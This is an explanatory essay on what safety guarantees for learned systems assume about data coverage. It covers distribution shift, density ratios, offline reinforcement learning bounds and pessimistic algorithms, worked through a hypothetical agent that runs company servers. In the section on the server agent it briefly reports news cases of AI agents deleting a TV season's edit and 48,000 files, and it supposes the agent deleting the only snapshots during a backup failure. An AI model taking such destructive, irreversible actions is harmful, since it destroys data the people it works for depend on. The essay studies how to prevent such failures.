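# What safety guarantees assume about data covering dangerous situations

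## What a safety guarantee promises and how it depends on data

A safety guarantee is a proved statement that a system will cause no harm, or will cause harm less often than a stated rate, provided that listed assumptions hold. Regulators have long demanded strict evidence of safety for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. Researchers now try to prove safety guarantees for learned systems, which get their behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. These guarantees usually assume that the examples, or the tests, resemble what the system will meet in use. This is hardest to ensure for dangerous situations, because people avoid them and so record few of them.

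Every guarantee therefore has the form "if these assumptions hold, harm is at most this likely". Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the form out for cyber-physical systems, such as cars and drones, in which software controls physical equipment. They separate an abstract guarantee, which someone has proved about a model of the system and its training data, from an operational guarantee, which concerns the real machine in its real surroundings. An assumption joins the two:

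abstract guarantee + assumption ⇒ operational guarantee

If the assumption is false, the proof is still correct but applies only to the model. One example is the assumption of "no distribution shift", meaning that what the system observes in operation follows the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles with no intervention from its test driver. One can conclude that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only in the same operating domain. Human drivers may get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, in which case the test record would no longer reflect current traffic. The paper advises assuming that the distribution will shift, since powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

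Published guarantees often omit such conditions. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Safety was the most common guarantee. More than half of the assumption labels concerned modelling, while explicit conditions on the neural networks were rare, even though networks now do much of the perception and steering in these machines. AI companies' safety policies can have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits one company with admitting that its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) need many assumptions, but marks it down for not stating them.

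### An agent that runs servers

Suppose an AI agent runs a company's servers and learned from a log of 1,000,000 decisions by human operators. The operators routinely delete old snapshots, which are saved copies of a disk from an earlier time, whenever disks fill up. This is harmless while the backup system works. In 10 of the log entries, the backup system was down. Snapshots may be the only copies left in that situation, and the operators did not delete any in those 10 entries.

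Similar accidents have made the news. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how a Swedish production lost the finished edit of a whole season in 2026. The programme director blamed a failed backup system for making the loss permanent. A newspaper's sources said an AI agent had deleted the edit, but the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". In another case, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a folder that points to another folder, so an ordinary deletion can reach files elsewhere.

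A state is a description of the situation when the agent makes a decision. For the server agent, one state is "disk 95% full, backup system down". An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as "delete old snapshots" or "page an engineer". A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The operators also had a policy, although nobody wrote it down, and the log is a sample of the decisions they made under it.

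Occupancy is how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. If the agent deletes snapshots with the backup system down in 20 of every million decisions, its occupancy of that pair is 20 in a million. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use a version that gives later steps less weight, but plain frequency is enough here. Occupancy depends partly on how the policy's own actions affect the states it visits. An agent that restarts the backup service too often will find it down more often than the operators ever did, so changing the policy alone can shift a system's occupancy away from that of its data.

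### Comparing the log with deployment

The data distribution is how often each situation occurs in the process that produced the log, and the deployment distribution is how often it occurs once the agent is at work. The density ratio of a situation is its deployment frequency divided by its data frequency. Suppose the agent meets a failed backup system in 50 of every million decisions, perhaps because it also works at night, and otherwise acts much as the operators did:

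| Situation | Log, per million | Deployment, per million | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup running, any action | 999,990 | 999,950 | about 1 |
| Backup down, an action that operators also took | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| Backup down, delete old snapshots | 0 | 20 | infinite |

The last entry follows Jiang and Xie's convention that a non-zero value divided by zero is infinity. A count of zero in only ten logged chances does not prove that the true frequency is zero, but we assume below that it is, as it would be if the operators' handbook forbade the deletion. The data include a few cases where the backup was down and many where snapshots were deleted, but none where snapshots were deleted while the backup was down.

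Two further terms describe how one gets from a finite log to a statement about a distribution. A PAC bound ("probably approximately correct") is a statement that, with confidence 1−δ over the draw of the data, the error rate is at most ε. Jiang and Xie start from the simplest example. Fix a prediction rule, test it on n independent cases, and with probability at least 1−δ its true error rate lies within

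√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the rate observed. For a million cases and 95% confidence this comes to 0.00136, or about 1,360 in a million. The state "backup down" makes up 10 in a million. The rule could fail every single time in that state without disturbing the bound. Sharper formulas exist for very low error rates, but a bound on an average always leaves room for a rare state in which everything goes wrong. When the object is a policy, PAC has a slightly different sense: Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a promise that, with probability at least 1−δ, the learned policy's value comes within ε of the best possible.

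The other term is exchangeable, which means that the order of the data carries no information and the next case is statistically like the past ones. Independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d.) are the usual example. Server logs are a poor example because the ten entries with the backup system down may all come from a single bad night, which would make them closer to one observation than to ten. Jiang and Xie acknowledge that successive steps of one run depend on each other, but they treat the entries as independent and describe this as a standard simplification.

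### Splitting deployment in two

These pieces give an inequality that any guarantee based on data must account for. Let z be a pair of state and action, Q(z) its frequency in the data, P(z) its frequency in deployment, and f(z) the chance that it ends in failure. The derivation requires f to be the same in the data and in deployment. In the standard terms, which Chen and Xia (2025) use in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, a covariate shift changes how often situations occur, and a concept shift changes what follows from a given situation. The derivation allows covariate shift but not concept shift. If the company moves to a storage system on which deletion behaves differently, f changes and the inequality no longer applies.

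Now choose a number C and call a situation covered if its density ratio is at most C.

1. The deployment failure rate is the sum of P(z)·f(z) over all situations. Split it into a sum over covered situations and a sum over the rest.
2. In covered situations P(z) ≤ C·Q(z), so their sum is at most C times the sum of Q(z)·f(z), which is at most C times the failure rate in the data.
3. In the remaining situations nothing limits f(z) except that a probability cannot exceed 1. Their sum is at most the sum of P(z), which is the uncovered share, u.

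Putting the parts together:

**deployment failure rate ≤ C × failure rate in the data + u**

*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) cites this as a classical result, the strong converse lemma, and states it for the case where the data distribution gives some probability to everything that can happen in deployment. The three steps still hold without that condition, because situations that the data never contain have an infinite ratio, which exceeds every C, so they are included in u.

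Suppose the operators' failure rate is exactly 2 per million decisions. With C = 3, the first two rows of the table are covered and u is 20 in a million, so the bound is 3 × 2 + 20 = 26 failures per million decisions. The inequality holds for every C, so we can choose the one that gives the lowest bound. With C = 1, the second row is no longer covered and the bound is 2 + 50 = 52. With C = 100, it is 200 + 20 = 220, because the operators' failure rate is multiplied by far more than is needed to cover the first two rows. Liu and colleagues also prove a tighter version, which counts only the part of P(z) above C·Q(z) for a poorly covered situation. This lowers the bound from 52 to 42 at C = 1 but changes nothing at C = 3, because Q(z) is zero for the forbidden deletion.

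In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) prove a corresponding bound for the total reward a policy collects. The bound has an on-support part, whose sampling error shrinks as the log grows, and an off-support part for visits the data do not cover.

### Why more data leaves u alone

Suppose two companies have identical servers and operators. The first has an off-site copy not recorded in its log, so deleting snapshots while the backup system is down does no harm. The second has no such copy, so the same deletion always destroys customer data. Because the operators never delete snapshots in that state, any given log is equally likely at either company, however long it is. Any method that computes a bound from the log alone must therefore give both companies the same bound. At the second company, the agent fails this way 20 times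 per million decisions, so a valid bound there must include all 20.

Chen and Xia explain that, in probability theory, the chance of an outcome given a situation is arbitrary outside the region where the data distribution has any weight, and no sample can estimate it. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, likewise show that in imitation learning, if the expert's states in training and in use do not overlap, even infinite demonstrations cannot determine what the expert would do in the new states. They give the example of a car trained only on dry, sunny roads that then meets a blizzard. For learning from a fixed log, Steier concludes in a survey that an infinite density ratio rules out consistent improvement of the policy without further assumptions.

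The difficulty is that the log contains no examples of the deletion while the backup is down. The state "backup down" is only rare, so a log a hundred times longer would contain about a thousand examples of it, but still none of the deletion in that state.

Observation can measure u, but it cannot reveal what happens in the cases u counts. Goel and colleagues assume access to recordings from the new environment that show which states an expert visits but not what the expert does there, and they use these to learn when a policy should stop. The company could similarly let its agent propose actions without carrying them out, and count how often it proposes the deletion while the backup system is down. This would give only a rough figure for u, because the operators' actions would still determine which states come next. To learn the consequences, somebody has to delete the snapshots. Doing so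 on a test server addresses the problem by changing the data distribution, but it assumes that the test server fails in the same way as the live one.

### What can take the place of the missing data

There are seven usual ways of dealing with the uncovered share:

- Assume that it is zero, as Jiang and Xie do when they make a finite largest density ratio an explicit condition of a bound.
- Restrict the policy, so that the agent never takes an action in a state where the operators did not take it.
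- Extrapolate from neighbouring situations, as Chen and Xia do by assuming that the predictor and the measure of its error change only gradually from one case to the next.
- Model the world, by writing down how backups, snapshots and disks affect one another and proving the agent safe within that description.
- Assume the worst, by valuing the deletion at the lowest figure that the log allows.
- Ask a mentor, by handing the decision to a trusted engineer whenever the situation is unfamiliar.
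- Limit the damage, for instance by keeping deleted snapshots recoverable for thirty days, so that a mistake costs little even if it is no less frequent.

Restricting the policy and asking a mentor have different limits. Restricting the policy stops the agent from taking unfamiliar actions, but it can still end up in an unfamiliar state whatever it does. Asking a mentor works only if the agent can recognise the state it is in. If the monitoring service reports a dead backup system as healthy, the agent sees an ordinary full disk, for which the log contains thousands of deletions, and has no reason to ask.

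Three families of guarantee build on these remedies. Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from logged decisions without further trials, and its bounds depend on how well the log covers the new policy. Test-based certificates use a record of test runs to put a limit on the failure rate, so they depend on which situations the tests included. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that generating tests provides little assurance without a case that the tests are adequate, including for hazardous combinations of conditions. A routine deletion during a backup failure is one such combination. Guaranteed-safe AI, the programme of Dalrymple and colleagues, replaces the missing examples with an explicit model of the world and a proof relative to that model, so the model has to include the failing backup system.

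## Measuring how well logged data cover a new policy

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log either to predict how well a new policy would do or to search for a better one. To judge a guarantee for either task, we have to find the term that measures coverage, work out its size for the policy in question, and check the proof's other assumptions.

### Reweighting whole runs

Importance sampling makes the fewest assumptions. It gives more weight to those logged runs that the new policy would produce more often. Suppose the log holds n separate runs of H decisions each. At each step t of a run, take the probability that the new policy π gives to the logged action a_t in state s_t, and divide it by the probability that the logging policy π_D gave to the same action. The product of these H ratios is the weight of the run:

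weight = π(a₁|s₁)/π_D(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_H|s_H)/π_D(a_H|s_H)

The method multiplies each run's total reward by its weight and averages the results over all runs. It doesn't require a model of how servers behave, because the servers' probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the weight. The average is correct in expectation as long as the logging policy gives some probability to every action the new policy might take.

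If no single ratio exceeds C_A, no weight can exceed (C_A)^H. Jiang and Xie derive from this that, with probability at least 1−δ, the error is at most about

V_max × √( (C_A)^H × log(1/δ) / n )

where V_max is the largest total reward possible. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to (C_A)^H. With C_A = 2 and H = 20, this factor is 2²⁰, or about one million. Jiang and Xie call this the "curse of horizon".

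They illustrate it with a system that has one state and two actions. The logging policy picks an action by tossing a fair coin, and the new policy always takes the first action. A run of 20 steps has a non-zero weight only if the coin picks the first action all 20 times, which happens about once in a million runs. Yet a hundred runs contain about a thousand trials of that action, which is plenty to learn its reward. Importance sampling cannot use these trials because it treats every sequence of actions as a separate case.

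The factor stays small if the new policy hardly differs from the old one. For example, it is only 2.7 when C_A = 1.05 and H = 20. It is also not a problem when H = 1, and companies use the method for these one-step decisions, often adding a little random exploration so that every action appears in the log.

The method fails for the server agent because the operators never delete snapshots while the backup system is down. No logged run contains that deletion, so the estimate leaves out the new policy's runs that do. The only sign is that the weights, which should average 1, fall short by the probability that a run of the new policy includes an action the operators never take. At 20 such deletions per million decisions and 20 decisions per run, the shortfall is at most 0.0004, which sampling noise easily hides.

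### Deriving the bound for value functions

The coin example is easy because every sequence of actions passes through the same state. Methods that estimate a value function use this fact. The value Q(s, a) of a policy π is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ) over all future steps, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about 20 steps. J(π) is the expected total discounted reward under π from the starting state.

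"Reward" can be any quantity between 0 and some maximum R_max. For a safety question, we can set it to 1 for a decision that destroys data and 0 for any other. J then measures harm, and the aim is to predict it accurately.

The true value function satisfies the Bellman equation, so the value now equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value at the next step. For any other function f, the two sides differ, and the difference at a given state and action is the Bellman error of f there. The derivation by Jiang and Xie has four steps.

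1. **Make the Bellman error small on the log.** Let F be the set of functions that the method may choose from and |F| their number. The method picks the f in F whose estimated squared Bellman error on the log is smallest. With probability at least 1−δ, the root-mean-square Bellman error of f under the data distribution is then at most about V_max × √( log(|F|/δ) / n ), where n now counts single decisions.

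2. **Turn Bellman error into prediction error.** Follow π along a run and add up the discounted Bellman errors. Each step contributes f at the current state, minus the reward, minus γ times f at the next state. The next step contributes that last term again with the opposite sign, so the two cancel. What remains is the value that f predicted at the start minus the rewards that actually came. The error in J is therefore exactly 1/(1−γ) times the average Bellman error over the occupancy of π. This is the telescoping lemma.

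3. **Move from the policy's distribution to the log's.** Step 1 controls the error where the log has data, but step 2 needs it where π goes. Let C be the largest density ratio between the two. Since π visits no pair of state and action more than C times as often as the log does, the mean squared error under π is at most C times the mean squared error under the log. Taking the square root turns C into √C.

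4. **Combine the three results.**

**error in J ≲ V_max/(1−γ) × √( C × log(|F|/δ) / n )**

The sign ≲ omits a constant factor that is the same for every problem. V_max equals R_max/(1−γ). The second factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the telescoping lemma, because small errors can add up over the whole horizon. The logarithm accounts for choosing among |F| functions with confidence 1−δ. It grows slowly, and having a thousand times as many functions adds only 6.9. C is the concentrability coefficient of π. In the coin example C is 2, whereas the factor for importance sampling was a million.

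Step 1 assumes that F is complete, meaning that for any f in F, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation computed from f is also in F. The method needs this assumption because the log shows only one outcome for each decision, so a squared gap between the two sides of the equation mixes the error of f with randomness in what happened next. The method has to estimate the random part with a second function from F and subtract it.

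### The bound for the server agent

Suppose the new agent restarts the backup service so often that it finds the backup system down once in 1,000 decisions, while the log contains this state once in 100,000. If the agent then acts as the operators did, the density ratio is 100. The error bound grows with the square root of this ratio, so it is ten times what it would be at a ratio of 1. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of n, the company needs a hundred times as much data to bring it back down.

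Suppose the log has one million decisions, γ = 0.95, F contains a million functions, the confidence level is 95% and the hidden constant is 1. Multiplying J by 1−γ gives the rate of harm per decision. At a ratio of 1, the bound on the error in this rate is 20 × √(16.8/1,000,000) = 0.082, or 82,000 per million decisions. At a ratio of 100, it is 820,000 per million. The operators' own failure rate was 2 per million, so even with perfect coverage, this formula and this log could not show that failures are rare. The formula is better suited to comparing policies by rewards that arrive at almost every step.

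Now suppose the agent deletes old snapshots in a fifth of the cases where it finds the backup system down, which makes 200 deletions per million decisions. The log contains no such deletion, so C and the right-hand side are both infinite, and the bound gives no information about the policy, even though 99.98% of its decisions are of kinds that the log contains. Splitting off the uncovered share, as in the inequality of the first section, still gives some information. No Bellman error can exceed V_max, which is 20 here, so the uncovered deletions add at most 200 × 20 = 4,000 per million to the error in the harm rate. The factor of 20 is needed because a prediction at one decision can be wrong about everything that follows it. More logging by the same operators would not reduce the 4,000.

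### Which policies the log has to cover

The bound above concerns a single policy chosen in advance. Searching for the best policy is harder, because a method that picks the highest estimate tends to pick a policy whose estimate is too high because it has little data. The simplest guarantee therefore replaces C with the largest coefficient of any policy, a condition called all-policy coverage. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a limit on the density ratio for every distribution that any policy could produce at any step. The amount of data their bounds require grows in proportion to this limit.

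All-policy coverage is a demanding requirement. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a choice between two actions where the log consists mostly of the good one. A good policy is easy to find from such a log, but C still has to be large enough for the policy that always takes the bad action. For the servers, all-policy coverage would require the log to include many deletions during backup failures, because one possible policy always deletes during such a failure.

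Single-policy coverage requires the log to cover only the policy that the learned policy is compared to. Pessimistic methods, which the next section describes, need no more than this. The guarantee is also weaker, because it ensures only that the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy the log covers well. A much better policy may exist that the log does not cover.

How small C can get depends on the environment as well as on the log. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines coverability as the lowest all-policy coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. It never exceeds the number of states times the number of actions, and it can be far smaller. If the server readings contain thousands of numbers but everything that matters depends on whether the disk is full and whether the backup system is up, there are effectively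 only four states. With three actions, some data distribution has a coefficient of at most 12. Low coverability means that a good dataset could exist, but collecting it may mean causing accidents. In this example, somebody would have to delete snapshots during backup failures in about one decision out of six.

### Covering features instead of situations

Many methods describe each pair of state and action by a list of d numbers, its features, and predict the value as a weighted sum of them. If the set of such functions is complete, the Bellman error is also a weighted sum of features, and a less demanding measure, the coverage coefficient, can replace the density ratio. The coefficient is the largest value, over all choices of weights, of the weighted sum's mean square under the new policy divided by its mean square in the log. Jiang and Xie point out that it can be finite even when the density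 ratio is infinite, since the log only has to contain variation in every direction of feature space that the policy uses.

Suppose the server agent uses three features: a constant 1, "backup down" and "delete". The log contains ordinary decisions, deletions with the backup running, and other actions with the backup down. These three combinations are enough to determine all three weights. The predicted harm of the unlogged deletion then follows by arithmetic:

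harm(down, delete) = harm(down, other) + harm(running, delete) − harm(running, other)

All three terms on the right are close to zero, so the method predicts that deleting snapshots during a backup failure is almost harmless. The coefficient is about 100 because the deletion now counts the same as any other visit to the state "backup down".

This bound is valid only if the features correctly represent harm in the dangerous situations. Harm must be a sum of separate effects, each of which appears in the log in some harmless setting. That condition fails here because the deletion destroys data only in combination with the failed backup. The designer can add a fourth feature that is 1 for this combination and 0 otherwise. That feature is 0 throughout the log, so its weight can take any value, and the coefficient becomes infinite again.

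| Kind of coverage | Applied to | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| All-policy | every possible policy | infinite |
| Single-policy | new agent that acts as the operators did | 100 |
| Single-policy | new agent that sometimes deletes while the backup is down | infinite |
| Feature, three separate effects | the same deleting agent | about 100 |
| Feature, with the combination added | the same deleting agent | infinite |

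The last two rows describe the same agent, log and servers. Leaving out a feature made the bound finite but did not make the deletion safer. When a guarantee relies on feature coverage, one should therefore check whether any property that separates dangerous cases from safe ones is constant throughout the data. If so, the finite coefficient reflects an assumption about danger that cannot be tested with the data.

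### When good coverage is not enough

Completeness is an awkward assumption because adding a function to a complete set may make it incomplete. In most of statistics, adding functions can only improve the best available approximation to the truth. Researchers would prefer to assume only realizability, meaning that F contains the true value function. Several negative results show what goes wrong when one drops either completeness or the limit on C.

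Chen and Jiang considered dropping the limit on C. They kept realizability and completeness and let the algorithm choose its own data distribution. Their environment is a tree in which each of |A| actions leads to a new branch, down to a depth of H. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, except for one that gives it with probability ½ + ε. Finding that leaf takes on the order of |A|^H/ε² samples, because samples from one leaf give no information about the others. With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has about a million leaves. The density ratios in this tree are exponentially large for any data distribution, so the result does not contradict the bound above. An accident that requires one exact sequence of 20 actions would be just as hard to find in a log, however well someone designed the logging.

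Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, kept feature coverage but replaced completeness with realizability. Their conditions are otherwise generous:

- The value function of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of d known features.
- The data cover all directions of feature space as evenly as possible (the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is 1/d, the highest value it can have).
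- There are only two actions, and the number of states is proportional to d × H.

Even so, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a given policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9. With d = 10 and H = 10, this is about ten million samples.

The difficulty comes from one state at each step that never appears in the data. Its features make its value √(d/2) times that of the ordinary states. The method has to infer its value from theirs, which multiplies any estimation error by √(d/2), and this happens again at each earlier step. In the example with d = 10 and H = 10, the policy is worth either 0 or 1, but the only evidence in the log is whether the rewards at the final step average 0 or 0.0003. The density ratio is infinite here because the data never include the extra state, which the features appeared to cover but did not. With a single step,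 a modest amount of data is enough to learn under the same conditions.

Chen and Jiang had conjectured that the remaining combination, a small density ratio with realizability, is insufficient. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their construction has two actions and an all-policy coefficient of at most 16. F has only two members, and every policy's value function is one of them. If there are S ≥ 9 states and γ is between ½ and 1, any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples will, in some environment of this family, choose a policy that falls short of the best by a constant fraction of the largest possible reward. If a state consists of 60 yes-or-no readings, S is about 10¹⁸, so this bound is about a million samples.

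The proof relies on data from states that no policy can reach. One action leads to a known reward and the other to a random member of a large group of intermediate states. In one version of the environment, half of the group is reachable and each reachable state succeeds a quarter of the time. In the other, a quarter is reachable and each reachable state succeeds half of the time. The right action differs between the two versions, but the log samples the whole group evenly, so it shows success in one case out of eight in both. The failures also look the same. Only repeated visits to the same intermediate state could distinguish the versions, and these are rare in a large group.

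Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, compares this to a cleaning robot whose data include episodes where somebody placed it on a shelf it could never reach by itself. The same could happen if the server company pads its log with artificial failures that cannot occur in production. The theorem gives a reason to label artificial entries and check that real runs can reach them, though it does not show that such padding always does harm.

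Foster and colleagues show that part of the problem remains even when the log comes only from policies that somebody actually ran. The number of samples required is then, up to a constant, the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), for any chosen limit C of at least 64. How much this rules out depends on C. With C = 100 the second term is about 9, so the theorem excludes almost nothing, whereas with C = 640 it is about a million.

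Whole runs are better evidence than a shuffled collection of single decisions. Che describes a 2024 result by Tkachuk and colleagues, who proved that complete runs, all-policy coverage and values linear in known features are together sufficient. The number of runs required grows as C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε², where ε is the permitted loss in value. For C = 16, H = 20, d = 10 and ε = 1 this is around 10¹⁸, so the guarantee holds in principle but is not practical at this size. Learning a model of the environment instead of a value function also avoids the need for completeness. Chen and Jiang show that a limited C is then enough if the candidate models include the true one.

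All of these lower bounds are for the worst environment that meets the stated conditions, and a real server may be much less difficult. Still, they show that a low C alone is not a guarantee. If a claimed bound is stated with coverage and realizability but without completeness or some substitute for it, an assumption is missing.

### What one can measure in place of C

C compares two distributions, and the log reveals only one of them. To predict how often the server agent will find the backup system down, we would have to know how its frequent restarts affect that system, and the log shows this only to the extent that the operators made similar restarts themselves. If C refers to the optimal policy, we don't know the policy either, because that is what we are trying to find. Jiang and Xie note that C is available in problems with a single state, where it is one divided by the probability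 of the action in the log, but generally not in other problems.

Coverage is also hard to measure for rare states. A state that occurs once in ten million decisions has a 90% chance of being absent from a log of one million. If it is absent, nobody can tell from the log alone whether its density ratio is large or infinite.

Steier recommends estimating substitutes for C before deployment. He suggests treating an estimate below 30 as a sign of reasonable coverage. Between 30 and 100, the team should check the learned policy with a separate evaluation, and above 100 it should not deploy the policy until it has more data. These cut-offs are rules of thumb, not derived from any theorem. The server agent's ratio of 100 is exactly at the upper cut-off.

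The most direct substitute is to estimate density ratios for the logged decisions, clip extreme values to keep the estimates stable, and report the upper quantiles. In the server example, only 10 entries in a million have a ratio of 100, so even the 99.99th percentile is about 1.

Another measure is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It estimates how many entries from the new policy would be as informative as the log. For the agent that acts as the operators did, it is about 911,000 out of a million. It improves to about 941,000 for the more dangerous agent, which deletes snapshots in a fifth of backup failures. This happens because the deletions do not appear in the log and so carry no weight, while the ratio for the remaining actions falls from 100 to 80.

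Ridge leverage scores avoid this problem because they do not depend on logged weights. They measure how far the features of a proposed action lie from those in the log, and one can compute them for each decision as it comes up. With the three separate features above, a routine decision scores about 1. During a backup failure, paging an engineer and deleting the snapshots both score about 91,000, so the score is high in the rare state but does not distinguish the dangerous action. If the combination of state and action has its own feature, deleting the snapshots scores about twelve times as high as paging. With neural networks, a common shortcut is to use the last layer as the features, but Jiang and Xie warn that this breaks the theoretical guarantee.

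Steier distinguishes a lack of coverage, which calls for better data, from a wrong set of functions, which calls for a richer set. To detect the second problem, he suggests measuring Bellman errors on data held back from training and checking whether they grow with the horizon. The three-feature model would pass this test, because its three weights can fit the three logged combinations exactly and all of its error is in the fourth, unlogged combination.

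When the estimates are poor and nobody can collect the missing data, Steier advises moving the new policy closer to the one that produced the log. This lowers C but may lose some of the improvement the new policy was supposed to bring.

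## Keeping a learned policy close to its data

Some algorithms penalise a new policy for acting differently from the operators who produced the log. Pessimistic algorithms instead lower the estimated value of any action for which the log has little data. The policy can then depart from the operators' habits only where the log supports doing so.

### Subtracting a penalty

In each state, a pessimistic algorithm follows three steps:

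1. Estimate the value of each action from the log.
2. Subtract a penalty that grows as the number of log entries for that action falls.
3. Choose the action with the highest value after the penalty.

Suppose the disk is full, the backup system is down, and values run from 0 (very bad) to 1 (very good). The penalty in this example is 1/√n for an action with n log entries, and an action with no entries gets the same penalty as an action with one:

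| Action | Log entries | Estimated value | Penalty | Value after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page an engineer | 7 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Extend the disk | 3 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Delete old snapshots | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.05 |

The estimate of 0.95 is an extrapolation, such as a neural network might make after training on thousands of harmless deletions made while the backup was running. The penalty leads the agent to page an engineer instead of deleting the snapshots, as it otherwise would.

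The penalty also matters for actions that appear in the log. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that choosing the action with the highest average can go badly wrong even with a large log. For any log size of 500 entries or more, there is a choice between two actions in which this rule loses almost 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule favours actions that the operators tried only once or twice and that happened to go well.

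For decisions over several steps, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, start at the last step and work backwards, applying the penalty at each step. A state where the data cover every action poorly gets a low value, which lowers the value of earlier actions that lead to it.

### What the guarantee compares

Call a penalty valid if no estimate is off by more than its penalty. For a single decision, the guarantee then follows from three inequalities:

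- The true value of the chosen action is at least its value after the penalty.
- That is at least the value after the penalty of any other action a, because the algorithm chose the highest.
- That in turn is at least the true value of a minus twice the penalty of a. The estimate can be too low by one penalty, and the algorithm subtracts another.

The chosen action is therefore worse than a by at most twice the penalty of a. The penalty of the chosen action itself has dropped out, so the log need not cover bad actions well in order to rule them out. Jin and colleagues prove the same for a sequence of decisions:

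**shortfall in total reward ≤ 2 × the penalties added up along the best policy's path**

The argument also works with any other policy in place of the best one, which gives the single-policy guarantee described in the last section.

Rashidinejad and colleagues express the shortfall in terms of C, the concentrability coefficient of the policy used for comparison. With S states, N log entries and discount factor γ, it is at most

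min( 1/(1−γ), √( S × C / ((1−γ)⁵ × N) ) )

up to constants and logarithms. If C is infinite, only the first term is left. It equals the largest total reward possible, so the bound excludes nothing. They do not treat infinite C as a separate case, but their lower bound settles it. For γ of at least ½, it shows that in the worst case no algorithm can keep the shortfall below a constant times

min( 1/(1−γ), S/((1−γ)²N) + √( S(C−1) / ((1−γ)³N) ) )

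For any fixed N, this also reaches 1/(1−γ) once C is large enough. So without further assumptions, no algorithm can make up for an infinite C.

The theorem of Jin and colleagues does not require C to be finite, but an unlogged decision still carries the largest penalty, and only data on that decision can reduce it. Such decisions add to the bound in proportion to how often the policy makes them. If 200 of every million decisions a policy makes are missing from the log, only those 200 carry the largest penalty.

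Both results compare rewards and put no absolute limit on harm. If the operators were careless, a policy nearly as good as theirs may be careless too. If the reward leaves out data loss, the guarantee does not cover it. Even if the reward is 1 for each decision that destroys no data and 0 otherwise, accidents could make up the whole permitted shortfall. The operators caused 2 accidents per million decisions. With four states, C = 3, γ = 0.95 and a million log entries, the formula permits about 310,000 more accidents per million decisions than the comparison policy causes. For a log that comes entirely from the comparison policy, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a faster rate, which lowers this excess to about 32,000.

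### Safe behaviour from wrong rewards

Experimental results are much more favourable than these bounds. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward, and trained agents on the result. They trained about 16,000 agents in all, using five algorithms, 15 datasets from simulated walking robots and 15 tasks for a simulated robot arm. For the walking tasks, they repeated each training run with 10 random seeds and tested every final policy over 50 episodes.

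Two provably pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, generally learned good policies from the wrong rewards on walking datasets where longer recordings also had higher scores. In a few cases, these policies did better than ones trained on the true reward. Both algorithms' policies also kept the robots from falling for longer, whichever reward they were trained on. IQL and CQL, which are popular among practitioners, were less reliable.

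This happens because a recording usually stops when the robot falls, and a pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to whatever comes after a recording ends. The algorithm therefore favours actions that keep the robot in states with plenty of data. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward it is given among policies that stay within the data. If the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay in those states, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability.

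The data can include unsafe behaviour, because one can remove the unsafe states afterwards. Li and colleagues tried this on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. They deleted every step that had a safety cost and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest. Both performed comparably to the best specialised safety algorithm for each task, even though the specialised algorithms used the full data. Safety costs were generally low, except in tasks where the robot must circle near a boundary. Li and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

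For the server company, this is the strongest argument for pessimism. If the company rewards the agent only for free disk space, deletion looks good in every situation. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will still not delete snapshots during a backup failure if it has an alternative that the logs cover well, because no log entry shows what happens after such a deletion.

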